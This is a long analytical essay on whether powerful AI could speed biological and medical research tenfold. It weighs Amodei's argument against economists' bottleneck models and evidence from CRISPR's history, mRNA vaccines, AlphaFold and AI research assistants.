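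In the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 1/2, AI that is infinitely good at 30% of research tasks makes research only 1.4 times as productive, while AI that is ten times as good at 80% of the tasks makes it 3.6 times as productive. A virtual biologist that can run experiments as well as interpret them would therefore speed up research much more than a brilliant adviser that only interprets them. This supports Amodei's decision to include laboratory work in his definition.

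*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), another paper from the conference, models which questions human and AI geniuses would each take on. In the model, routine workers apply existing knowledge, while geniuses create new knowledge, which is harder the further a question lies from what is already known. When geniuses are scarce, they should mostly work on questions at the edge of a field instead of those midway between known answers. Once AI geniuses arrive, human geniuses move to the questions farthest from existing knowledge, where they have the greatest comparative advantage. AI may still be better at these questions, but its lead is smaller there than elsewhere. In the long run, AI could completely displace routine knowledge workers if it became nearly as efficient as human geniuses.

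If this division of labour held in biology, AI would quickly fill in the gaps between known results, while humans would still have to work on the questions furthest from existing knowledge. Amodei is counting on AI to make the most original discoveries too. The model does not show that he is wrong, because AI's relative weakness at such questions is one of its assumptions.

According to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's summary, organisations would also take time to make use of the geniuses. Most workplaces run on routines that avoid the need to solve unusual problems, so the first geniuses would have too little to do until managers redesigned the work.

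### Getting from ideas to output

Tyler Cowen, whom Amodei names as a source of the worry that other shortages will limit AI, set out his argument in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, February 2025). He starts with what economists call cost disease. When productivity rises fast in one industry, its products become cheap, and slower industries take up a larger share of spending. Much of the American economy already consists of government, education and other sectors that Cowen expects to adopt AI slowly or badly, and he offers university faculty senates as an example. He argues that as AI improves, these sectors will increasingly determine the economy's average productivity growth.

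Cowen also uses an example from medicine, in which AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs and the rate at which regulators approve them becomes the limit. Energy and employees who dislike AI could also be limits, and humans may soon be the weakest members of teams that include AI. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread. Cowen expects AI to spread faster but guesses that it will add only half a percentage point to annual growth, which after thirty years would make incomes about 16% higher than they would otherwise have been. Cowen stresses that none of this reflects doubts about the technology itself. But past growth is a weak basis for predicting the effects of a technology that might break the pattern, and Cowen admits to having no satisfactory explanation of why growth has been so steady.

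Goldschlag and Ozimek look for barriers among companies. They suggest that new methods now spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, that slower growth in the labour supply since the 1970s has lowered the rate at which people start businesses, and that large firms use political connections to hold off competitors. None of these is an established cause. They could also matter for medicine, because a good treatment helps few patients until ordinary hospitals adopt it.

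By late 2026 this position no longer depended on expecting AI to progress slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still argue that changes in people and institutions will set the pace of its effects. They disagree with Amodei mostly about how fast intelligence can find ways around human obstacles.

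### The case for much faster growth

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replies that little in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. Any new idea in the model raises productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey argues that in practice, companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at whichever task was holding them back, because removing a weak link is so profitable. Amodei makes a similar assumption when he expects AI to find ways around the limits. This is probably Coey's most important objection, but effort aimed at a bottleneck can still fail. Drug companies, for example, have had strong reasons to speed up clinical trials, yet trials remain slow.

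Coey also points out that the model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself faster than it improves the rest of the economy. It leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow as quickly as companies built computers. And it relies on decades of data from before AI became useful, though AI may change how productive research is. Coey concedes that proposing changes to the model is far easier than making them. Digital workers would still leave physical tasks undone, and those tasks would become the weak links.

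In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examine whether AI could raise the world's growth rate about tenfold, a jump comparable to the Industrial Revolution. People are the one major input that a richer economy cannot quickly multiply. If AI could do their work, companies could invest their income in more AI workers, whose output would pay for still more. They consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judge most of them unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted.

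In Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, companies invest 20% of output, their capital is worth two and a half years of output, and 5% of it wears out each year. The capital stock therefore grows by 20/2.5 − 5 = 3% a year. If machines did all the work and each unit of capital produced four times as much, the same rate of investment would make the capital stock grow by 27% a year. Since capital would then be the only input, output would grow at least as fast.

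The weak-link model therefore allows for explosive growth once the last human tasks are automated, and much of the dispute is about when that will happen. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because robots should match a typical human at general physical work by about 2030. After that, the remaining weak links would be inputs such as energy, and the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks would no longer matter. The argument is sound if robots reach that level on schedule, but it extends a trend in computer-based tasks to physical ones without much direct evidence. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews another model in which growth can become explosive even with bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough.

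### Medicine and GDP

All these forecasts are about total output, but Amodei's central prediction is about medicine, which can improve without raising output. GDP counts what people pay for, so a cheap vaccine that keeps people out of hospital might even lower it for a time. Conversable Economist suggests that better health may matter more for human welfare than AI's effect on growth, especially if people gain decades of healthy life.

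American economists often value a prevented death at about $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. Jones used this figure in his talk to estimate that lowering one person's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. GDP would include only the price of the treatment that lowered the risk.

National statistics can also miss rapid change in a small part of the economy. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, describes a paper by economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada in which America's "AI economy" is growing by 2,000% a year, though the growth is hard to see in GDP.

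In Jones and Tonetti's data, productivity in computer manufacturing grew by 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017, roughly ten times the long-run average for American business, yet overall growth did not take off. Medicine could likewise advance at ten times its old pace while GDP grew by 2 or 3% a year. But drug developers must wait to see what happens to patients, whereas computer makers could test a new chip as soon as they had built it.

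## Why a few key discoveries could speed up biology tenfold

Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up in biology depends on a claim about where biological progress comes from. His argument has four premises:

1. Biology produces perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique for measuring living things or changing them precisely. Together these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress.
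2. The rate of such discoveries depends mainly on how many talented, creative researchers are looking for them.
3. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so different teams can pursue them at the same time.
4. Powerful AI would supply millions of biologists more talented than any now working.

Amodei concludes that the rate of key discoveries could rise at least tenfold, and that most other advances in biology and medicine would follow. His examples of key discoveries include CRISPR, advanced microscopes, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and optogenetics, which makes a neuron fire when a researcher shines light on it. Such tools matter because they help researchers get around the complexity of living things. For example, a biologist who can switch off a single gene can see what it does without first understanding everything else in the cell.

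Amodei gives no source for the figures in the first premise, and his conclusion holds only if the rest of biology speeds up as much as the key discoveries do. Suppose key discoveries drove half of all progress, and only that half sped up tenfold. If the two halves add together, total progress would be 5.5 times as fast, close to the bottom of his forecast range.

Genome sequencing gives some reason to doubt that medicine advances as fast as its tools. According to McCarty, the price of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, but biologists' ability to read DNA has improved faster than their ability to understand it. Markov Bio likewise argues that basic research has sped up more than medicine has. Some of the benefit may still come, since a new tool can take decades to lead to a treatment, but a delay that long would not fit into Amodei's five to ten years.

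### The virtual biologist

Amodei's virtual biologist directs experiments as well as analysing data, so he compares it to a principal investigator, the scientist who heads a laboratory and tells graduate students which experiments to run.

Suppose a tumour contains more of some protein than healthy tissue does. A data-analysis program can report the correlation, but a virtual biologist would also test whether the protein makes the tumour grow. It would order cells in which the gene for the protein no longer works and compare their growth with that of ordinary cells. If no existing method could measure the difference, it would try to invent one. Amodei's argument depends on this ability to invent methods, because most of the discoveries on his list are ways of getting better data or of intervening in cells.

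### What held up CRISPR

Amodei offers three signs that a shortage of talent limits the rate of key discoveries. First, a tiny number of researchers make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Second, many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, which he says was known since the 1980s as part of the bacterial immune system but took another 25 years to become a gene-editing tool. Third, successful projects often started with little money or as afterthoughts.

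Biologists in the 1980s knew much less than this implies. They had seen a strange pattern in bacterial DNA, but nobody knew it was related to immunity. The table is based on the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *A Tool for Genome Editing* (2020) and Lander's longer history, *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016).

| Date | Step | What it had waited for |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | A Japanese team reports an odd repeated sequence in *E. coli* | |
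| 1993–1995 | Francisco Mojica finds similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe and concludes that they must do something important | Someone to take an interest |
| 2003–2005 | Mojica and others match the DNA between the repeats to viruses | More virus sequences, then a willing journal |
| 2007 | Philippe Horvath and colleagues prove that bacteria use the system to resist viruses | The idea of immunity, then experiments |
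| 2008 | Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer show that it attacks DNA, and predict gene editing | Proof of immunity |
| 2011 | Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jörg Vogel and colleagues find a missing component | New sequencing machines |
| 2012 | Two teams program the system to cut chosen DNA in a test tube | Knowledge of the parts |
| January 2013 | Two teams report editing human cells | Adapting the system to human cells |

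Missing data caused one of the longest delays. Mojica had already tried to match spacers, the stretches of DNA between the repeats, to known sequences and had found nothing. By August 2003 the public databases had grown. He searched them with 4,500 spacers, and 88 resembled known sequences. Two-thirds of those matched viruses or plasmids, which are small pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria. Even then, 98% of the spacers resembled nothing in the databases, so a cleverer person making the same comparison in 1995 would probably have failed too.

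Horvath worked for a company that made bacterial cultures for yogurt and cheese. He and his colleagues infected bacteria with viruses and found that the survivors had inserted pieces of viral DNA between their repeats. Microbiologists could have done much the same experiment in the 1990s if they had suspected that the repeats were part of an immune system. Instead they wrongly guessed that the repeats regulated genes or repaired DNA, among other roles. Enough AI biologists could have tested all of these guesses and the right one at the same time.

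After 2007, a lack of ideas was no longer the main obstacle. Within about a year, Marraffini and Sontheimer had predicted gene editing. They also considered rebuilding the system in a test tube, but the version they were studying had nine genes and nobody understood it well enough. Charpentier had used a computer to pick out a promising region near the repeats, but could not follow it up until she and Vogel used new sequencing machines to catalogue the bacterium's RNA. The RNA molecule they found there proved essential. When Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna mixed the cutting protein, Cas9, with its guide RNA, it cut the target DNA only if they added the new molecule too. Better ideas might have saved a decade or so before 2007, but probably much less afterwards.

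The timing of the discoveries also suggests that they weren't held back simply by a shortage of talent. Three teams published the link between spacers and foreign DNA within eight months in 2005, and two teams independently programmed Cas9 in 2012. When several groups make the same discovery at almost the same time, the most likely reason is that the data or tools they needed had just become available.

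The other two signs fit CRISPR only partly. Lander credits about a dozen scientists and their collaborators, working in twelve cities. They were a tiny share of the world's biologists, but several did this work before they were 30, according to an extract published by WBUR (2016), so they had little record of earlier success. Feng Zhang, who led one of the teams that edited human cells, fits better because he had already helped develop optogenetics. Mojica did work cheaply, turning to computer searches because his university gave him hardly any money or laboratory space. But he searched databases that others had filled at great expense. Genome sequencing, which is also on Amodei's list, benefited greatly from a 15-year plan that the American government began in 1990.

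Vence's *"Heroes of CRISPR" Disputed* reports criticism that Lander's history did not disclose his institute's part in a patent dispute over the technology. But the Royal Swedish Academy gives the same dates for the main steps up to 2012, and the causes of delay do not depend on who deserves the credit.

Some of the delay came from journal rejections, not from a lack of ideas, data or tools. Four journals rejected Mojica's paper, which took 18 months to appear, and four rejected a French team's paper on the same finding. AI biologists might not have persuaded the editors either.

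### What held up mRNA vaccines

An mRNA vaccine gives cells temporary instructions for making a protein, usually from a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. In *Developing mRNA for therapy* (2025), Katalin Karikó, one of the technology's inventors, writes that it took hundreds of scientists about 60 years to get from the discovery of mRNA in 1961 to the first approved product. In 1978 researchers put mRNA into mammalian cells and the cells made the protein. From 1984 researchers could produce mRNA for any protein. By 1993, according to *mRNA-Based Personalized Cancer Vaccines*, researchers had an influenza vaccine that activated the right immune cells in mice.

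It took another 27 years for an mRNA vaccine to reach the public. The molecule broke down easily, was hard to get into cells and caused inflammation. Most companies working on such vaccines gave up in the 1990s because stable formulations cost too much. Karikó and her colleagues later showed that replacing some of mRNA's building blocks with naturally occurring variants let it avoid detection by the immune system. *Progress and prospects of mRNA-based drugs in pre-clinical and clinical applications* dates this finding to 2005. *Oral mRNA Vaccines Against Infectious Diseases* explains that the vaccines also needed tiny fatty particles to carry the mRNA and, for COVID-19, a stabilised form of the virus's spike protein.

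Researchers seem to have lacked the idea of changing the building block, and more of them might well have found it sooner. The companies left because of cost, a problem that a better formulation might have solved, so intelligence could have helped there too. Amodei himself mentions the lack of support for the inventor of mRNA vaccines, but in that case funders failed to back a good idea, and producing more good ideas would not by itself make them choose better.

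The history supports his premise that much of this work can be done in parallel. Researchers could design a better fatty particle without first solving the inflammation problem, and could stabilise a viral protein without finishing either. The CRISPR discoveries depended more on one another, but some of that work also overlapped. Zhang began trying Cas9 in human cells in early 2011, more than a year before anyone published the test-tube results.

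### The missing failures

CRISPR and mRNA vaccines are both successes, and looking only at successes can mislead. Suppose that 1,000 small projects and ten large ones looked for new tools, and that ten small projects and five large ones succeeded. Two-thirds of the successes would have come from small projects, although a large project was 50 times as likely to succeed. To show that ingenuity matters more than money, Amodei would need to know how many small projects failed.

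Hindsight also makes discoveries look overdue. Bacterial genomes contain many unexplained patterns, and in 1987 nothing suggested that the one now called CRISPR would become the basis of a gene-editing tool. Amodei has a good reply, which is that millions of AI biologists could investigate every pattern without knowing in advance which one mattered. That would work well for computer searches, but in the laboratory every false lead would use up cells, equipment and somebody's time.

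### Why ten times and not a hundred

Amodei thinks a hundredfold speed-up is possible but unlikely, because experiments take time and many must be done in sequence. A century of progress in one year would require many things to work the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes and laboratories.

Parallel work can shorten some parts of research but not others. If a hypothetical gene therapy needs five experiments before anyone tries it on patients, and each depends on the result of the one before, the five can't be run at the same time.

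| Experiment | Length |
|---|---|
| Find which gene to target, in cells | 3 months |
| Test ways of delivering the therapy to cells | 3 months |
| Treat mice | 6 months |
| Treat mice with an improved version | 6 months |
| Check long-term safety in monkeys | 12 months |

The experiments take 30 months in all. If human biologists also spend 90 months planning, analysing and raising money, the project takes them ten years. An AI that did all of that other work instantly would finish four times as fast, but a million AIs would be no faster than one because the experiments would still take 30 months.

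Working in parallel raises the chance of success. If each therapy has a 5% chance of passing all five experiments, a team that tried one therapy after another would need 20 attempts on average, which would take 50 years even at the AI's speed. If a hundred teams each tried a different therapy at once, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, after the same 30 months. This assumes the therapies fail for unrelated reasons. If all hundred teams shared a mistaken belief about the disease, they could all fail.

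Laboratories could also save time by starting an experiment before the previous one finishes. If the first experiment will narrow ten genes to one, they could begin the second on all ten and drop nine later. This saves three months but makes the second experiment ten times as large. Planning ahead for three such choices would mean preparing for 1,000 combinations.

The delay matters most when one discovery makes the next possible. If each new generation of tools took 30 months, four generations could be developed in ten years, but not even one could be finished in a single year. Amodei's estimate of a tenfold speedup is a judgement about how far parallel work can make up for such delays, and he does not derive it from a calculation like this.

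### Data, disease and laboratory capacity

Many scientists doubt that AI biologists would have enough usable data to learn from. In August 2026 the publication Transformer pointed out that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from a large, clean database of structures, and that nothing similar exists for cancer. It quotes the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, who says researchers have piles of data but do not know how to clean and categorise it, or even whether they can. Cleaning the data would not fully solve the problem, because biologists often need to know what causes what, and existing data mostly show which things occur together.

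The best reply is that a virtual biologist would run new experiments and invent better measurements. Transformer objects that measuring a cell's contents kills the cell, so nobody can watch a tumour evolve. But McCarty describes Live-seq, a method that draws as little as a trillionth of a litre of fluid from a living cell and reads the RNA in it. Amodei expects AI to produce many such tools. The harder problem is that some of the most valuable data come from watching people or animals age, fall ill and respond to treatment, which can take years. Better instruments can extract more data from those years, but they cannot make a disease progress faster.

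A second objection is that biologists understand too little about most diseases to know what to look for. Dattani and Trefethen's *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines* (2025) describes a divide between people who expect AI to unlock biology within a few years and the many practising scientists who think the human body is too complicated for that. It quotes the biologist Claus Wilke, who lists protein design problems that papers from 2003 to 2009 described as solved but that researchers were still working on in 2025.

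But doctors do not always need to understand a disease to treat it. Dattani says the Chinese scientist Tu Youyou went through more than 2,000 traditional remedies, tested dozens of them and found artemisinin, a malaria drug. In the 1990s, researchers tested another drug, xanomeline, against Alzheimer's disease. It unexpectedly reduced hallucinations but also caused vomiting, so they shelved it. Other researchers later paired it with trospium, a drug that blocks its effects outside the brain, and the combination was approved for schizophrenia in 2024. The clue had been available for decades, so this is arguably a better example than CRISPR of a discovery that could have come earlier. Trefethen hopes AI will spot more such opportunities. Dattani adds that most candidates would still fail in experiments on cells, animals and people.

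Laboratory capacity may be the most serious obstacle. McCarty puts the price of making DNA at about $0.10 per letter, so a 3,000-letter gene costs about $300. If a million AI biologists each ordered one such gene a day, they would spend $300 million a day, or about $110 billion a year. Lander reported in 2016 that American government agencies and foundations were spending just over $40 billion a year on all biomedical research. Robots also cannot yet do much of the laboratory work. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a biotechnology company, told Transformer that no machine can match the human hand, and the article suggests that robots able to handle wriggling mouse pups may be years or decades away.

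In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further and argue that the world economy is too small to support transformative medicine. They think AI would help patients most by first making the world richer, and that a shortage of medical researchers is not the main problem.

Amodei would reply that new tools can make experiments cheaper as well as better. McCarty thinks cutting the price of DNA another hundredfold would be one of the best ways to speed up biology. That would reduce the $110 billion bill to about $1.1 billion, but the price has not fallen since 2020. A nonprofit called E11 Bio is trying to cut costs by a similar factor in neuroscience. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping every connection in a mouse's brain would take 17 years and $10 billion, and E11 hopes to develop technology that could do it for less than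 $100 million.

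## Evidence from AlphaFold and AI-run research

The best-known case of AI speeding up biology is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Amodei calls it a "proof of principle", though one from a narrow tool in a narrow field. DeepMind released it in 2021, so economists have had time to measure its effects. AI systems that propose or run experiments are closer to Amodei's virtual biologist, but they are newer, and most of the evidence about them comes from single demonstrations.

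### The protein-structure problem

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, of which almost all organisms use 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, and have done so for hundreds of millions of proteins.

Finding a protein's shape is much harder. The usual method is to grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the shape from the pattern they make. This takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more per protein, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). After five decades, researchers had published about 130,000 distinct structures, less than 0.1% of the number of known proteins.

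A protein's sequence determines its shape, so a computer should in principle be able to work out the shape from the sequence, but it can't do this by trying every possibility. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. At 10¹³ shapes a second, trying them all would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

From 1994, a contest called CASP was held every two years to test methods of predicting protein structure. It used proteins whose structures experimenters had found but not yet released. Its main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a method places close enough to their true positions, and the organisers treated 90 as matching the accuracy of an experiment. Up to 2016, the winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020.

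### How AlphaFold predicts a shape

AlphaFold 2 begins by searching databases for related proteins, often from other species, and lining up their sequences. Related proteins tend to keep the same shape even as their sequences diverge. Suppose the 12th and 80th amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. If a mutation makes the 12th larger, the protein may stop working unless the 80th becomes smaller, so over millions of years the two tend to change together. When two positions change together across many species, they are probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

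Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how the network uses these clues. It keeps one table of the aligned sequences and another of the relationships between every pair of amino acids, and uses each table to update the other over 48 rounds. It also pushes the pairs towards consistency. For example, if amino acid A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 ångströms apart. A second part of the network then places each amino acid in space and adjusts its position and angle. The whole process repeats several times, each time starting from the previous answer, and ends with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every amino acid.

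AlphaFold predicts the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids in about a minute on one graphics processor, not counting the database search. In the 2020 contest, its typical error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms.

The network learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that structural biologists have been filling since the 1970s. Since the 1990s, they have had to deposit their structures there to publish. Training took about eleven days but used the structures of around 100,000 distinct proteins. Producing these again at $100,000 each would cost $10 billion. Jumper and colleagues also had the network predict about 350,000 further structures, then trained a new version partly on the most confident predictions. This improved accuracy, but the first version had to learn from experimental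 structures.

### What AlphaFold leaves out

AlphaFold 2 usually predicts one shape for each protein, though many proteins change shape as they work. Its accuracy drops sharply when databases contain fewer than about 30 related sequences. It also leaves out drugs, metal ions and other things that attach to proteins. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind introduced in 2024, can include many of these.

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, checked 102 predictions directly against X-ray data. They looked especially at side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another and often touch a drug. At least 7% of the side chains in the more confident parts of the predictions clearly contradicted the data. The figure was 2% when they compared pairs of experimental structures of the same protein. Even where AlphaFold's confidence was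 above 90, about a tenth of the amino acids were more than 2 ångströms out of place. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses and checking important details by experiment.

Researchers also cannot tell from a correct shape whether blocking the protein would help a patient, or whether a drug that blocks it would be toxic. John Jumper, who led AlphaFold's development, has cautioned that AlphaFold does not mean biology is "solved", according to *Quo Vadis?* (2026).

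### What AlphaFold changed

Hill and Stein counted 61,638 experimental structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024 and found no decline after DeepMind released its first 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021. If predictions could replace experiments, deposits should have fallen. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so biologists were not just finishing old projects.

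The predictions did make some experiments easier. To turn an X-ray pattern into a structure, researchers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein. When nobody had solved a similar one, they often had to use slower methods. Hill and Stein found that before AlphaFold, researchers used the faster method about 40 percentage points less often for these proteins than for others. By early 2024 the gap was less than 10 points, because a prediction could serve as the starting structure. Yet the total number of structures barely rose, perhaps because growing crystals and collecting data still took as long as before.

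The largest evaluation of AlphaFold's users is by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*. They worked at the Innovation Growth Lab, which acknowledges Google DeepMind's support for the study.

One study analysed 5 million publications, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. It compared work that cites AlphaFold with ordinary structural biology and with work that cites other leading new methods.

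| Outcome | Difference from ordinary structural biology |
|---|---|
| Experimental structures submitted | 45–49% more |
| Papers per researcher | 2.5% more |
| Papers per laboratory | 5.1% more |
| Chance that a patent cites the work | 23–34% higher |
| Chance that a clinical article cites a given paper | About twice as high |
| Chance that a clinical article cites a given researcher's work | No clear difference |

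The other new methods did about as well as AlphaFold for papers and patents. Google DeepMind (2025) highlights the doubled rate of clinical citations, but the evaluators call the effect on applied work "moderate and mixed" in Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding*.

A 45–49% increase in structures and Hill and Stein's flat total could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) report in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers that cited AlphaFold. If AlphaFold had raised that group's output by 45%, the total would have been only about 7% higher, which is easy to miss in noisy data. The real effect may also be smaller, because productive scientists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to correct for this but acknowledge that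 they cannot show that AlphaFold caused the increase.

Hill and Stein provide a stronger test of whether AlphaFold increased research that builds on protein structures. AlphaFold revealed a great deal about proteins whose structures were unsolved but little about those already solved, so they compared how research on the two groups changed, using 546,646 proteins and the papers that expert curators had linked to them. After AlphaFold's release, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to research on the solved ones, and this relative rise reached 35–40% by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, so AlphaFold is the likely cause. But scientists may have switched from solved to unsolved proteins, so the relative rise does not show that biology as a whole sped up.

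One such project began with a protein called Bouncer, which zebrafish eggs need for fertilisation. Andrea Pauli's laboratory did not know how Bouncer recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for Tmem81, a sperm protein, led the team to suspect that it joined two others to form a complex that attaches to Bouncer, and they then did experiments to confirm this.

Hill and Stein found no similar rise in early drug research. They counted published tests of whether candidate drugs attach to particular proteins, and in the three years after AlphaFold's release these tests did not shift towards the newly revealed proteins. The estimates are imprecise, and companies keep many of their tests secret. A shortage of possible targets is unlikely to explain the lack of a shift, since drugs might work on as many as 4,500 human proteins and approved drugs target only about 15% of those. Hill and Stein think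 it more likely that researchers don't yet know enough about what the newly revealed proteins do in disease, which takes experiments on cells and animals to find out.

### AI systems that propose experiments

Google's Co-Scientist uses several AI agents that generate hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and rewrite them. Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also analyses the results of some kinds of experiment and updates its hypotheses. *Nature* published papers on both in May 2026. Anthropic has used Claude to design binders, which are small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target.

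| Project | What the AI did | What people did | What experiments showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia (Co-Scientist) | Suggested existing drugs that might treat it | Set the goal, chose which drugs to test and tested them | The drugs inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish |
| Liver scarring (Co-Scientist) | Suggested three targets and existing drugs that act on them | Wrote one prompt and ran the tests | Drugs reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |
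| Retinal disease (Robin) | Suggested a process to target, a drug and follow-up studies, and analysed data | Carried out the laboratory work | Results supported the drug as a candidate and pointed to new targets |
| Protein binders (Claude) | Designed the proteins | Wrote a long prompt, and two outside firms made and tested the designs | Some designs attached several times more tightly than the best published result |

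Google Cloud's *Accelerating Scientific Breakthroughs with AI* (2026) describes the oncologists' role in the leukaemia work. The single prompt comes from a researcher quoted in PsyPost's *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*. Co-Scientist also proposed how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team that had studied the question since 2015 had already reached the same answer in the laboratory, so that case tested whether the AI could match a known result.

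*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* asks which level of claim each validation supports.

A drug that inhibits leukaemia cells in a dish is worth testing further, but it may fail to help patients. Nature Asia (2026) reports that Robin's suggestions also need animal tests and clinical trials. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls the hypotheses from both systems largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". Demonstrations like these lack a comparison group. To measure how much the AI helped, researchers would need to test its suggestions alongside an equal number from experts, without knowing which were which.

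The binders give a better idea of how quickly AI can work. Designing one from scratch used to take protein engineers months per target. But making and testing the designs still takes weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Anthropic puts the typical success rate in the field at 10 to 15%, so the designs still have to be tested.

### Laboratories that run themselves

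A self-driving laboratory uses AI to choose experiments and robots to carry them out. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example called Coscientist. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* distinguishes it from Google's similarly named system. Coscientist planned well-known chemical reactions and wrote the code for the machines that performed them. People moved the plates of chemicals between machines but did not make the decisions.

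A more ambitious project, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, tried to make 58 inorganic materials that computers had predicted. It mixed and heated powders, used X-rays to identify the product, and chose a new recipe if the first one failed. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of the materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated X-ray analysis was unreliable and that many of the products were probably known compounds.

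### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

As CNN reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. Even if each agent worked no faster than a human, that is almost 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years for one person working full time.

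The announcement led to a dispute over credit. According to CNN, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the announcement described "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than the company suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, as *The New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

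If Mestre is right that the findings match, and the agents had no help from the Copenhagen work, they repeated in a day a discovery that specialists had already made. That would be impressive even if the agents weren't first. If people steered them towards the discovery, the result is weaker evidence of what AI can discover on its own.

As of early October, nobody knew what the system did. CRISPR's repeats also went unexplained for about 20 years. Agents might shorten such a gap considerably by proposing many explanations at once, but somebody would still have to test them in living cells.

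### Effects on scientists' work

Many scientists now use AI for ordinary tasks. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 22% of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work.

In September 2026, Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study of 637 scientists in Britain and America. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. If they spent all the saved time on research, they could do about 16% more work in a 50-hour week. These are the scientists' own estimates, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the earlier study of programmers showed.

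About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year still tests only ten when AI raises its supply of ideas from 12 to 24. But it can choose those ten from a larger pool, so its results may improve even as its backlog grows, if scientists or AI can tell which ideas are promising.

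AI may also change which questions scientists study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of 41 million papers, found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and that AI's adoption narrowed the range of topics studied by nearly 5%. More productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the difference in publication rates does not measure how much AI raises output.

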